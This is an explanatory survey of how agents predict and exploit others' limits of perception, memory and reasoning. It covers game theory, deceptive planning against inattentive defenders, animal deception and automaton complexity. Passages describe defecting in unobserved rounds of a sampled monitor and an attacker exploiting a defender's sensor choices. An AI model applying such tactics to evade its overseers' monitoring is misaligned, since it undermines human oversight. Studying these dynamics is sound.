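# How Agents Model and Use Other Agents' Cognitive Limits to Influence Them

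## Bounded agents, opponent models and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A bounded agent has too little perception, memory, computation or depth of reasoning about what others are thinking to always find its best action. People, animals, firms and computer programs are all bounded in this way. Another agent that knows about such a limit can choose its own actions to get the response it wants from the bounded agent, called the target. Game theorists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this influence mostly in very small games, where they can write down exactly what each side knows and what it could have earned by playing better.

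In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek against computer programs with known rules. In each round, both players pick one of two hiding places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the picks match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. One program, win-stay/lose-shift, repeats its last pick after a win and switches after a loss, so a player who has worked out the rule can predict its next pick from the last round. Against this program, a language model that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good moves) earned 38.3 points a match as seeker, which means it picked the right place in about 44 of 50 rounds. The same model earned 1.0 against a program that models how its opponent learns and lost 8.6 against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so its large gain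 clearly depended on the opponent. Xie and colleagues have no matching score from before the training, so it's unclear how much of the skill the training added.

Win-stay/lose-shift fails because its memory is short, and an agent with too little computing power to work out its best reply can be just as predictable. An agent also reacts only to what it perceives, so others can influence it by hiding, showing or faking things. It may also reason only a step or two about other minds. Depth of mentalising is the number of nested steps of "she thinks that I think" that an agent can represent, and an agent that goes one step further than its target may be able to mislead it. A naive learner adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff but treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, which gives the other agent a chance to teach it habits. Tillett's *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated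 Prisoner's Dilemma* instead follows the economist Ariel Rubinstein in dividing limits into knowledge, memory, information and computational ability. That list has no separate place for reasoning about other minds, which matters a good deal in deception.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made such limits part of the theory of choice. In *Rationality, bounded*, Simon (2008) defined bounded rationality as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. He had argued since 1955 that nobody can list every option, attach probabilities to all the consequences and then pick the best. Instead, people "satisfice", which means they settle for an option that meets some standard. *Bounded Rationality*, a short account of Simon's work, gives the example of a shopper who finds one jam good enough and buys it every month. In *Rationality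 in Psychology and Economics*, Simon (1986) insisted on separating the real world from the actor's perception of it and reasoning about it. Predicting what the shopper will buy requires the same separation, because her choice depends more on her standard and the jams she has noticed than on which jams are on the shelf.

### Opponent models

To deliberately use another agent's cognitive limits, an agent needs a model of how that agent chooses. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define such a model as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal, its beliefs, or a label like "aggressive". The usual name, "opponent model", comes from early work on chess and similar games, but the other agent can also be a partner.

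Early chess programs chose their moves by assuming a worst-case opponent that never errs. Real players err, often in regular ways, and researchers found that a program with knowledge of those limits could get better results than one that assumed perfect play. Carmel and Markovitch, whose work Albrecht and Stone survey, modelled players of games such as checkers. Their model represented a player's limit explicitly as the number of moves ahead it searches, and also included how it values a position. Their method fitted a set of values for each search depth, kept the combination that best matched the player's actual moves, and used it in the program's own search.

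The simplest way to build a model is to count past actions. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the probabilities of its next move. A plain count is useless against win-stay/lose-shift. A seeker who catches the program every round makes it switch every round, so the count settles near half and half even though the next pick is certain. Keeping a separate count for each possible outcome of the last round fixes this but needs more data. A round of hide-and-seek has four possible outcomes, so a model that looks back one round needs four counts, and a model that looks back five rounds needs 1,024, far more than a 50-round match can fill. Albrecht and Stone describe the general trade-off, in which a model that uses too little history makes unreliable predictions and one that uses too much learns too slowly.

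An agent that already knows the possible types of opponent can identify the one it faces much faster. It starts with a list of types, each a complete specification of behaviour, assigns each a probability and revises the probabilities after every action. Suppose the list contains win-stay/lose-shift and a coin-flipper, at even odds. Each action that fits win-stay/lose-shift doubles the odds in its favour, because the coin-flipper would have chosen that action only half the time. After five such actions the odds are 32 to 1. But the probabilities always add up to one over the types on the list, so if the true type is missing, the agent can become very confident in a wrong one, with nothing in the probabilities to indicate the error.

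An agent can also simulate the other's reasoning, as the harder programs in the hide-and-seek study do. The most basic of them learns how often its opponent picks each place. The next simulates a learner of that kind and responds to the move it predicts, and the one above that models the simpler ones. Each level takes more computation. Albrecht and Stone note that the method assumes a rational target, which is an awkward assumption when studying the target's limits.

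Good results don't prove that an agent models its opponent well. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on recorded play, and its payoff against one of the recursive programs rose, but its forecasts remained poor. On six recorded matches, their mean squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a constant guess of one half. GPT-5.4 had more trouble inferring the opponent's beliefs from the history than acting on them. It chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions, and in 96.3% when the researchers told it what the opponent believed. Each test covered only six matches, but together they show why forecasts, choices and payoffs should be measured separately.

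### Predicting and influencing

An agent can predict another agent correctly without being able to influence it. Suppose a hider chooses at random, with a 70% chance of picking the left-hand place. A seeker that has counted the hider's choices for long enough will always look left and earn an average of 0.4 points a round, but nothing the seeker does will change the 70%. An agent can influence only a target whose later actions depend on what the target observes.

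A win-stay/lose-shift player repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss, so an opponent can influence its next action by losing to it or beating it. This influence is of little use to the seeker, who gets the same payoff for catching the hider on the left or the right. It matters in games where a player does better if the target takes one action rather than another, and the prisoner's dilemma is the most studied of these.

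### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each player either cooperates (stays silent, in the story) or defects. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, the game looks like this, with the row player's points first:

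| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. In a single round, defection is always the best response, since it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* identifies mutual defection as the only Nash equilibrium in this game, because a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. Both players would nevertheless prefer mutual cooperation, which earns them 3 each. An agent's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Here it is 1, since defection guarantees 1 and cooperation guarantees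 only 0.

In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. A strategy is a rule that specifies a move after every possible history. Over the 200 rounds of Axelrod's first tournament, constant mutual cooperation earns each player 600 points and constant mutual defection earns each 200, which is also the security level. If the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates, each averages 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

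If both players know which round is the last, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. Neither player can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect then. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. This assumes that the players can carry it out, but a finite automaton (a strategy with a fixed number of internal states) cannot do so if it has too few states to count the rounds.

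Tit-for-tat, the simplest conditional cooperator, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it only has to remember one round. A player who always defects against it in a 200-round match earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, for a total of 204. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 500, and always cooperating earns 600. The best response is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 602.

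A player who only forecasts the next move does badly against tit-for-tat. It correctly expects tit-for-tat to cooperate, so it defects to get a payoff of 5 instead of 3, and then does worse later because tit-for-tat defects in return. To do well, it has to model how tit-for-tat will respond to its moves.

When the end is uncertain, the incentive to cooperate depends on how likely the game is to continue. Let *w* be the probability of another round after each one. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − *w*), constant defection 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), and alternation, starting with a defection, 5/(1 − *w*²). Cooperation does as well as constant defection at *w* = 1/2 and as well as alternation at *w* = 2/3. No other deviation does better than both of these, so when *w* is at least 2/3, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself, and two players who use it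 are in equilibrium and always cooperate. Two constant defectors are also in equilibrium. Axelrod, in *How to Promote Cooperation*, describes the condition for cooperation as a long enough "shadow of the future".

Axelrod's first tournament had 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random. Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504 points a match, and it won again in a second tournament with 63 programs. A player who defects against a cooperator scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Tit-for-tat gets that 5 only after its opponent has already scored 5 against it in the same way, so it can tie a match but never win one. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, showed how much its tournament victory depended on the rules. They used the first tournament's scores to replay it as groups of five followed by a final among the group winners, for all 756,756 ways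 of drawing the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11.0% of these contests and another program won 30.0%. Tit-for-tat's record is good evidence that a conditional cooperator can do well, but weak evidence that tit-for-tat is the best one.

Being easy to predict may even help tit-for-tat. Axelrod credited part of its success to its clarity, since a player who understands the rule can see that cooperation is in their interest. But while both sides cooperate, a player who doesn't yet know the rule can't distinguish tit-for-tat from a strategy that always cooperates, and can find out only by defecting. Against an unconditional cooperator, this test and every later defection each earn 2 points more than cooperation would. Against tit-for-tat, one defection followed by a return to cooperation earns 5 and then 0, where steady cooperation would have earned 6, so the test loses a single point. But against a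 strategy that never forgives, the player loses 2 points in every round after the test. Albrecht and Stone warn that an action meant to gather information about another agent can, as here, also change how that agent behaves.

### Exploitation and reciprocity

A player who keeps defecting against the unconditional cooperator gets 5 a round, while the cooperator gets 0. Game theorists say that such a player exploits the other, but they don't mean it as a criticism. In this payoff sense, an agent exploits another when it gains more because the other fails to play its best response or can be steered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence, which nobody condemns. It mainly discusses the moral sense of the word, in which exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. Wood (1995),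 in *Exploitation*, defines exploitation as using a person by taking advantage of a vulnerability. On his account it is not unjust by definition, even if we typically think it shameful.

Unfair exploitation can leave both sides better off. John Locke imagined a seller who charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally costs 100. The captain is better off with the anchor than without it, but Locke still considered the price unjust. Most philosophers accept that such deals can be exploitative because they are in some way unfair, but they disagree about what makes them unfair. Extortion strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are similar to the anchor seller's deal. They can leave both players with more than 1, the payoff for mutual defection, while keeping the user's gain over that payoff at a fixed multiple of the other player's.

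Reciprocity means making one's own cooperation depend on the other's, so that each benefits from the other's response. Tit-for-tat does this, and Axelrod calls it "simple reciprocity" in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. But it also works by steering the other player, since a self-interested player cooperates with it only because its rule lowers the payoff from defecting. To evaluate such influence, game-theoretic accounts compare payoffs with best responses and security levels. Evolutionary accounts examine which strategies spread or survive in a population, and cooperative accounts examine what the parties gain together and how they divide it. Suppose an agent uses its knowledge of another's limits to steer it, and both end up with more than either could have secured alone. These standards can give different answers about whether the first agent exploited the other or reciprocated.

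## Influencing an agent through what it perceives and attends to

An agent acts on what it believes about its situation, and those beliefs depend on what it has observed. Another agent can therefore influence it without changing its payoffs. The influencer needs to know what the target can observe and what the target assumes about everything else, so that it can predict what the target will believe and do. It can then act where the target isn't looking, or show the target something that leads it to the conclusion the influencer wants.

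An opponent can exploit a tit-for-tat player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that sees the other's move only in every second round and assumes cooperation in the rest. If the opponent knows the schedule, it can defect in the unseen rounds and cooperate in the seen ones. It then scores 5 and 3 alternately, an average of 4, while the tit-for-tat player keeps cooperating and averages 1.5. Even if the target checks three rounds in every four on a known schedule, the opponent can average 3.5. But if the target picks the rounds to check at random, the opponent can't tell which defections will go unseen. A single defection gains 2 points but loses 3 in the next round if the target saw it, so it no longer helps the opponent once the target checks two-thirds of the rounds. Constant defection stops helping at half. Checking two-thirds of the rounds at random therefore protects the target better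 than checking three-quarters of them on a known schedule.

### Deceiving a defender that looks in the wrong place

Economists use the term "rational inattention" for ignoring information that takes more effort to collect or process than it is worth. A driver has to notice when the car ahead slows down, but can ignore the speeds of most other cars. But an agent uses its existing beliefs to judge what is worth observing, so if those beliefs are wrong, it may never look at the evidence that would correct them. People also miss major, unexpected changes when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call "inattentional blindness".

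Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, modelled this as a game between two players, here called the defender and the attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Only the attacker knows the true state of the game. At every step, the defender chooses a few sensors within a budget. For each possible state, it multiplies its uncertainty about whether the game is in that state by the difference in value between its best and worst actions there. It then picks sensors one at a time to make the sum of these products as small as possible, which directs its attention to where a mistake would lose it a lot of value.

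After reading its sensors, the defender updates its belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the attacker is playing its equilibrium strategy, and then chooses its own action on that basis. If the assumption is true, the defender loses little by being inattentive. Karabag and colleagues prove that when the sum never exceeds some number α, the defender's expected loss compared with perfect information is at most α/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's payoff relative to the step before.

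The attacker knows which readings the defender has received and what the defender assumes, so it can calculate the defender's belief and predict the defender's action. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is a best response to a defender who knows the state, but a defender with a false belief often acts differently, which gives the attacker a reason to depart from that strategy. At each step, it chooses the action that minimizes the defender's immediate payoff plus the defender's equilibrium value in the next state.

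If the attacker predicts the defender correctly, this never leaves the attacker with an expected return below its security level. At every step it can still take its equilibrium action, which would hold the defender to the equilibrium value of the current state whatever the defender did. It chooses another action only when the predicted result is at least as good, and it has the same choice again at the next step. The proof fails if the prediction is wrong. In hide-and-seek, a hider who picks a side at random guarantees an average of zero, but one who is sure the seeker will look left always hides on the right, and loses every round if the seeker looks right.

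Karabag and colleagues simulated a defender guarding the top row of an 11-by-11 grid. The defender can move only along that row, and the attacker tries to reach it as far from the defender as possible. The defender loses a point for each cell between them at the end. At each step, it can read either the attacker's horizontal or its vertical position, but not both, and each reading is exactly right 70% of the time. With perfect information on both sides, the defender's expected score is −0.894 when both play optimally. Against an attacker playing its equilibrium strategy, the defender with limited sensors averaged −0.958 over 1,000 runs, which is only slightly worse. Against an attacker that used the defender's beliefs to choose its moves, it averaged −2.876.

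The attacker gained by moving sideways early. An equilibrium attacker doesn't do this, because a defender who saw the move would have time to follow. The defender expected equilibrium play, so it rarely checked the horizontal position in the first six steps and believed the attacker was near the middle while it drifted towards an edge. When the defender did start checking, it at first kept its false belief and treated the correct readings as noise, because they didn't fit how it expected attackers to move.

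The attacker plans only one step ahead, so it exploits the defender's false beliefs but doesn't plan to create them. Karabag and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the attacker first goes left or right, and the defender must then match its action to an upper or lower position. The correct actions on the left are the wrong ones on the right. The defender can get a reward of 1 per step on the left and slightly less on the right, so an equilibrium attacker goes right, and the defender checks only whether the position is upper or lower. If the attacker goes left instead, the defender chooses wrongly at every step. With a reward of 0.9 on the right and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the defender's total falls from 8.1 to 0. An attacker would find this trick by planning two steps ahead but not one, though the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

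The researchers also tried 100 randomly generated games, each with ten states and ten sensors. The attacker gained from using the defender's beliefs whichever method the defender used to choose its sensors. If the defender could see the state, the attacker's best choice was its ordinary equilibrium strategy. These results aren't evidence about how real defenders behave, because the simulated defender never questions its assumption about the attacker or learns from its own payoffs. In the left-right game, a defender that noticed a long run of zero payoffs would have good reason to check the other sensor.

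### Persuading a receiver with few memory states

A target can also see every piece of evidence but be unable to keep track of it all. *Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025) studies a receiver who must decide whether the true state of the world is H or L. A sender knows the true state but wants the receiver to choose H regardless. The sender decides only whether to generate another signal, and it can't forge or hide evidence. Each signal is imperfect evidence of the true state. The receiver is a finite automaton with few memory states. It designs a protocol in advance, which is its rule for moving between memory states after each signal. The sender can see both the protocol and the receiver's current memory state.

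Suppose a receiver has three memory states and starts in the middle one. A signal for H moves it up and a signal for L moves it down. At the top it chooses H and stops listening, while at the bottom it leans towards L but keeps listening. If the sender keeps generating signals, enough signals for H will eventually arrive close together to take the receiver to the top, so it always ends up choosing H, even if L is true. A drug company could similarly run honest trials until a forgetful regulator had seen enough good results in a row. Liu and Miao show that the best protocols for learning from a source with no stake in the decision can also be manipulated this way.

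The receiver can protect itself by making the bottom state final as well, and by choosing L whenever the sender stops early. Stopping early then never helps the sender, and waiting for a lucky run no longer works because an unlucky one may end the process first. Liu and Miao prove that no other kind of protocol does better. If H and L are equally likely at the start and each signal is right with probability *q*, the most that a receiver with *m* memory states can achieve is to be right with probability

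*q*^(*m*−2) / (*q*^(*m*−2) + (1 − *q*)^(*m*−2)).

With signals that are right three times in four, this comes to 75% for three memory states, 90% for four and about 96% for five. (With four or more, the receiver can get arbitrarily close to the limit but can't reach it.) If the source has no stake, a receiver can approach 90% with three states, so facing a biased sender requires exactly one more memory state to do equally well. The sender gets H about half the time in this symmetric case, compared with every time against the unprotected receiver.

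The protection makes the receiver behave in ways that look irrational. Once it has decided, it ignores all further evidence, even when that evidence is free and would show it to be wrong. Just before deciding, it is very hesitant. A five-state receiver that moved one step after every signal would be right 90% of the time. It gets close to 96% if each confirming signal has only a tiny probability of moving it from a nearly final state to a final one, so it usually sees many more signals before committing. Because these moves are random, two identical receivers can see the same signals in the same order and settle permanently on opposite answers. With three memory states and the same signals, a receiver that starts with odds of 9 to 1 or more in favour of one answer does best to ignore the signals and act on its initial opinion.

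Liu and Miao suggest that voters who tune out the media after making up their minds may be protecting themselves in this way. They offer no data on voters, and they know of no tested explanation of indecision that treats evidence from an interested source differently from evidence that nobody controls. They also assume that the receiver can commit to its protocol and loses nothing by waiting. Under these assumptions, they show that a receiver can limit this kind of influence by deliberately becoming less responsive, but it will make some permanent mistakes as a result.

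### Signals as mind-reading and manipulation

Natural selection can produce similar influence without any agent calculating what another believes. In their 1984 chapter "Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation", the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that signals evolve as animals act as mind-readers and manipulators of each other. A mind-reader predicts what another animal will do next from regularities in its behaviour. A dog has to uncover its teeth before it bites, so a rival that retreats at the sight of bared teeth avoids being bitten. Once rivals respond in this way, the dog can manipulate them, driving them off by baring its teeth without going on to attack.

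"Mind-reading" here means prediction, with no claim about what the animal understands. It is an opponent model that selection or learning may have built. Where the two sides' interests conflict, Krebs and Dawkins expected an arms race in which receivers become harder to persuade and signals become louder and more repetitive. Where both sides gain from the response, they expected signals to become quieter and take less effort, since the receiver is already looking out for them.

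A manipulator needs an existing response to exploit. In sensory exploitation, a signal evolves to fit a bias that receivers already had for another reason. The zoologist Heather Proctor studied this in a water mite, *Neumania papillator*, whose females wait for small crustaceans and grab at the vibrations they make in the water. Courting males tremble their legs at similar frequencies, and females often grab them as they would grab prey. Proctor found that hungry females responded to males more than well-fed ones did, as expected if the males were exploiting a feeding response. Because a female preference could instead have evolved together with the male signal, biologists also look for signs that the bias is older than the signal, for example in related species whose males don't produce it.

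*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunts other spiders, can lure web-building spiders by triggering their feeding response. Many web-builders see poorly and find prey by vibrations in the silk. According to the review *Arthropod Intelligence?*, *Portia* moves and tenses the silk of another spider's web to make signals that control what the resident does. Some of these signals resemble the struggles of a small trapped insect, and the resident comes closer to investigate. *Portia* also takes advantage of moments when the resident can't sense much, a tactic biologists have studied in controlled experiments.

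### Representing a limit or being fitted to it

An animal that exploits another's perceptual limit may represent that limit. That is, it may have an internal state that stands for what the other can or can't perceive, which it can apply in new situations. Or it may follow a simple rule, such as "walk when the web shakes", that either evolved through selection or was learned by trial and error. All three produce the same behaviour in familiar conditions, so an experiment can distinguish representation from a simple rule only by creating conditions in which they lead to different actions.

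Wilcox, Jackson and Gentile (1996), in *Spiderweb smokescreens*, disturbed webs while four species of *Portia* stalked across them, mainly by blowing wind on the webs and shaking them with a magnet. All four species moved significantly further during disturbances than between them, and attacked more often. The disturbances apparently work as a smokescreen by interfering with the resident spider's ability to sense approaching footsteps. *Portia* used the tactic only against spiders, not against live insects, wrapped-up insects or egg sacs, which would not respond to footsteps as a web spider does.

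This selectivity rules out the simplest explanation, that shaking makes *Portia* walk faster. Wignall, Jackson and colleagues (2011) ran a similar check on *Stenolemus bituberus*, an assassin bug that also hunts spiders in their webs. When it was windy, the bugs stepped more often, walked more continuously and caught more spiders. Wind had no such effect on their walking in empty webs. The behaviour therefore serves to catch prey, but a rule such as "walk when the web shakes and there is a spider on it" would be enough to produce it. In *Eight-legged Tricksters*, Jackson (1992) used words like "deception" to describe what such behaviour achieves, and explicitly did not mean them to imply cognition.

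Defaulting to the simplest rule may also be a mistake. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* uses *Portia* to argue that researchers should base their starting hypothesis on what they know about the animal's ecology and nervous system. Jumping spiders have unusually large brain regions for learning and memory, and *Portia* hunts many kinds of spider with different habits, so complex cognition is plausible. *Portia fimbriata* also waits to advance on one larger species of spider until it is busy wrapping an insect. This makes it more plausible that *Portia* tracks the resident spider's attention in general, but it could still follow a separate rule in each case. A better test would give *Portia* a chance to learn which of two unfamiliar kinds of shaking hides movement. If it then advanced on a spider only during that kind, a ready-made rule would not explain the behaviour.

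*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) reports an experiment of this type. Ravens hide food and steal each other's stores, so it matters to them who is watching. Earlier studies had shown that ravens and jays guard their stores from observers, but the birds might have been responding only to the direction of another bird's head or eyes. The commentary *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes a test proposed by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes to get around this problem. Chimpanzees would try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that differ on the outside only in colour. A chimpanzee that later treats others according to the colour of their goggles must be using its own experience of how each pair affects sight.

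Bugnyar and colleagues used peepholes instead of goggles with ten hand-raised ravens, in two adjoining rooms with two windows between them. Each bird first hid food in one room, with other ravens in the next room and the windows either open or covered. The experimenters then taught each bird to look through a small hole in a window cover, watch a person hide cheese on the other side, and go round to find it. One male seemed afraid of the peepholes, so nine birds continued. In the test, the windows were covered, one peephole was open, and the next room was empty except for a hidden loudspeaker that played a raven's calls and wingbeats.

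The ravens hid their food faster with the peephole open than with the windows fully covered (P = 0.012 after correction for multiple tests), and they returned less often to improve the hiding places (P = 0.024). They still went back to look at their stores, so the strange sounds hadn't simply made them cautious. Both changes match what the birds did when another raven could see them. None of the birds had hidden food near an open peephole before or seen another raven look through one, so they couldn't have learned this response by trial and error. Bugnyar and colleagues concluded that the ravens had generalised from their own experience of looking through the hole.

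This is the best evidence among these animal studies that an exploiter or its victim represents what another can perceive, but it has gaps. Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between the peephole and open-window trials, but with only nine birds and a corrected P value of 0.08 for hiding time, this is weak evidence that ravens treat the two alike. They also ran no trials with an open peephole and silence, so the ravens may have been responding to the hole alone, whether or not they thought another bird was there. As a group, the ravens also failed to use the peephole's narrow field of view. They made an average of 2.78 stores where the hole gave no view and 1.78 where it did, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.297). Whatever the ravens represented was probably closer to "someone could see in" than to what the other bird would see.

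Findings about related birds are a reason for caution. *Jays are sensitive to cognitive illusions* reports that jays keep competitors from seeing or hearing where they store food, but stop when the watcher is a mate who will share the food. But *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021) reports little evidence that Eurasian jays respond to cues about what another jay wants and can see. Repeating the raven experiment with more birds would therefore be valuable.

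A magician can explain how a trick works, which may make it easier to tell whether the magician represents the audience's cognitive limits. In *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) using magic effects*, Garcia-Pelegrin, Schnell and colleagues (2021) performed three sleights of hand for six jays. In palming and the French drop, the magician pretends to pass an object to the other hand but secretly keeps it. In the fast pass, the object does change hands, but too quickly to follow. A jay got to eat the hidden worm if its first choice of hand was correct. The researchers also showed videos of the tricks to 80 people.

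IFLScience reported that the jays chose correctly in 70% of trials with the French drop, 60% with palming and 26% with the fast pass. Guessing would give 50%, so the fast pass misled them systematically, and Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues concluded that the other two tricks did not. The review *Development of cognition in corvids* attributes the difference to expectations. The French drop works on people because they expect one hand to take what the other offers, but jays don't share this expectation, even after long experience of people feeding them by hand. The fast pass works because both species have trouble following rapid movement. An agent that models a target on its own mind can therefore fail to influence a target with different habits of perception. The study tested only six birds, though, and doesn't show that jays use such limits against one another.

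Magicians may not understand why their tricks work. *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic* describes experiments that tested several explanations of the French drop, including that the audience follows the magician's gaze and that the moving hand captures its attention. Neither factor contributed to the effect, nor did muscular tension, which an eminent magician had suggested. Generations of performers have nevertheless used the trick successfully. Like the smokescreen of *Portia*, it can survive because it works, even if the explanation that comes with it is wrong.

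### Why receivers keep their biases

Selection or learning may not remove a response that deceivers exploit, because most of the events that trigger it may be genuine. A web spider that ignored the vibrations of small insects would be safe from *Portia*'s imitations but would starve. If being killed is as bad for the spider as missing a hundred meals, it still benefits from investigating every insect-like vibration as long as fewer than one in 101 comes from a predator. Biologists call this the rare-enemy effect. It also limits the deceivers, because when many predators exploit the same bias, it harms the prey more than it helps them, and selection or learning tends to remove it.

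A sharper sense could reduce the error, but it has drawbacks and physical limits. Wind hides footsteps, and a spider that attacked at every gust would waste energy and expose itself. Spiders do catch some intruders. *Fine-scale analysis of an assassin bug's behaviour* describes how the bug *Stenolemus giraffa* breaks the threads of the web as it approaches. Breaking threads alerted the spider in an estimated 14% of cases; an earlier estimate of 56% was probably inflated. The bug breaks more threads when it is windy, so it has partly countered the spider's defence. An arms race can therefore continue for a long time while both sides still make mistakes.

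A target also can't learn from a mistake it never discovers. A spider that *Portia* catches learns nothing, and the defender in Karabag and colleagues' simulation mostly reads the sensor that can't reveal its error. More experience helps only if some of it contradicts the false belief. A receiver could collect such evidence on purpose, like the tit-for-tat player who checks at random, but this would take attention that usually has better uses.

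Some biases would remain after unlimited experience. The receiver in Liu and Miao's model already uses the best or nearly the best protocol its memory allows, so training can't remove its stubbornness or hesitation without making its decisions worse on average. Manipulation may not harm the receiver, since in some mutualisms one partner manipulates the other and both benefit. Whether an agent should get rid of a bias depends on what it would lose by doing so and how often others use the bias against it.

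## Predicting and steering an opponent with less memory or computing power

An agent may see everything that happens and still be unable to store or process it all. Game theorists usually represent this limit with a finite automaton, like the receiver with few memory states in Liu and Miao's model. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state. One rule assigns an action to each state, and another determines the next state from the current state and what the other player has just done. The number of states measures how much the automaton can keep track of. Constant defection needs one state and tit-for-tat needs two.

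An automaton's size measures how hard a strategy is to carry out, but choosing a strategy is a separate problem. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) assumes that players can compare all strategies up to the size limit. He suggests thinking of them as very able players who must leave the actual play to limited machines.

### Finding the best loop

Tit-for-two-tats is a more tolerant relative of tit-for-tat that defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. It needs three states:

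| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 1 | 3 |

An opponent who knows this table can read it as a map, on which each move leads to a known place and earns a known payoff. In a long game, the average payoff depends only on the loop that the opponent ends up repeating, so the opponent just has to find the loop that pays most. Here there are four:

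| Opponent's repeated moves | States visited | Opponent's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1, 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Defect, defect, cooperate | 1, 2, 3 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The best response to tit-for-two-tats is to alternate between defection and cooperation, because it retaliates only after two defections in a row. In a 200-round match, a player who alternates, starting with a defection, and also defects in the last round earns 802 points, while the tit-for-two-tats player earns 297. Each would have earned 600 if both had always cooperated.

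Tit-for-two-tats has one more state than tit-for-tat but is easier to exploit, since alternating between cooperation and defection earns only 2.5 a round against tit-for-tat. But its tolerance is useful when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they keep taking turns defecting, while two tit-for-two-tats players would continue to cooperate.

The same method works against any known automaton. The best loop never needs to repeat a state, so it is no longer than the number of states, and a computer can find it quickly even if there are thousands. The exploiter doesn't have to be larger than the target. Alternation takes only two states, one fewer than tit-for-two-tats. In hide-and-seek, a seeker who knows the hider's automaton can run a copy in step with it and always look where the hider hides. Ben-Porath uses this construction to show that an automaton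 of the same size as the hider's is enough to win every round.

### How much larger the exploiter must be

An exploiter rarely has the target automaton's transition table, and a target that expects exploitation can pick its automaton at random. Hide-and-seek, which game theorists call matching pennies, is a good test of how much an automaton's size matters in this case, because a player can gain only by predicting the other. Suppose the hider chooses an automaton with *k* states and the seeker chooses one with *m*. Either player may choose at random, but the two automata then play forever without further randomness. The seeker averages zero if it can't predict the hider and earns 1 a round if it predicts every move.

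A large enough seeker can prepare for every possible hider. Ben-Porath constructs an automaton that identifies the hider's automaton from its moves and then switches to the part of itself that beats it. This takes about 10²⁵ states against a hider with ten. But he also proves that if *m* grows more slowly than exponentially in *k*, for example as *k*² or even *k*¹⁰⁰, the seeker's average payoff tends to zero as *k* grows.

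Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a short proof. The hider tosses a coin *k* times to make a list of hiding places, then repeats the list forever, which takes *k* states. The seeker carries only its current state from one pass through the list to the next, so with *m* states it has at most *m* ways of playing a pass. For each way, the probability of being right much more than half the time on a random list shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. If *m* grows more slowly than these probabilities shrink, then on most lists none of the *m* ways is right much more than half the time, however many passes the seeker has seen. If the hider has 1,000 states and the seeker a million, the probability that the seeker is ever right in more than 60% of a pass is at most 0.2%.

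A seeker does gain from having exponentially more states than its opponent. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that prediction becomes nearly perfect when the seeker's number of states, *m*, is around 2^*k*, where *k* is the opponent's number of states. With 2.001^*k* states, the seeker's average payoff tends to 1. With 1.999^*k* it falls slightly short, so the payoff does not jump suddenly at 2^*k*. If *m* grows at a clearly lower exponential rate, such as 1.5^*k*, the payoff stays below 1 by some fixed amount, but nobody has worked out exactly how the payoff rises with the rate. In games with more actions, the base changes from 2 to the number of actions of whichever player has fewer. In *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, Neyman uses "effective prediction" to mean the larger player's ability to play a best reply in most rounds, whatever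 the payoffs are.

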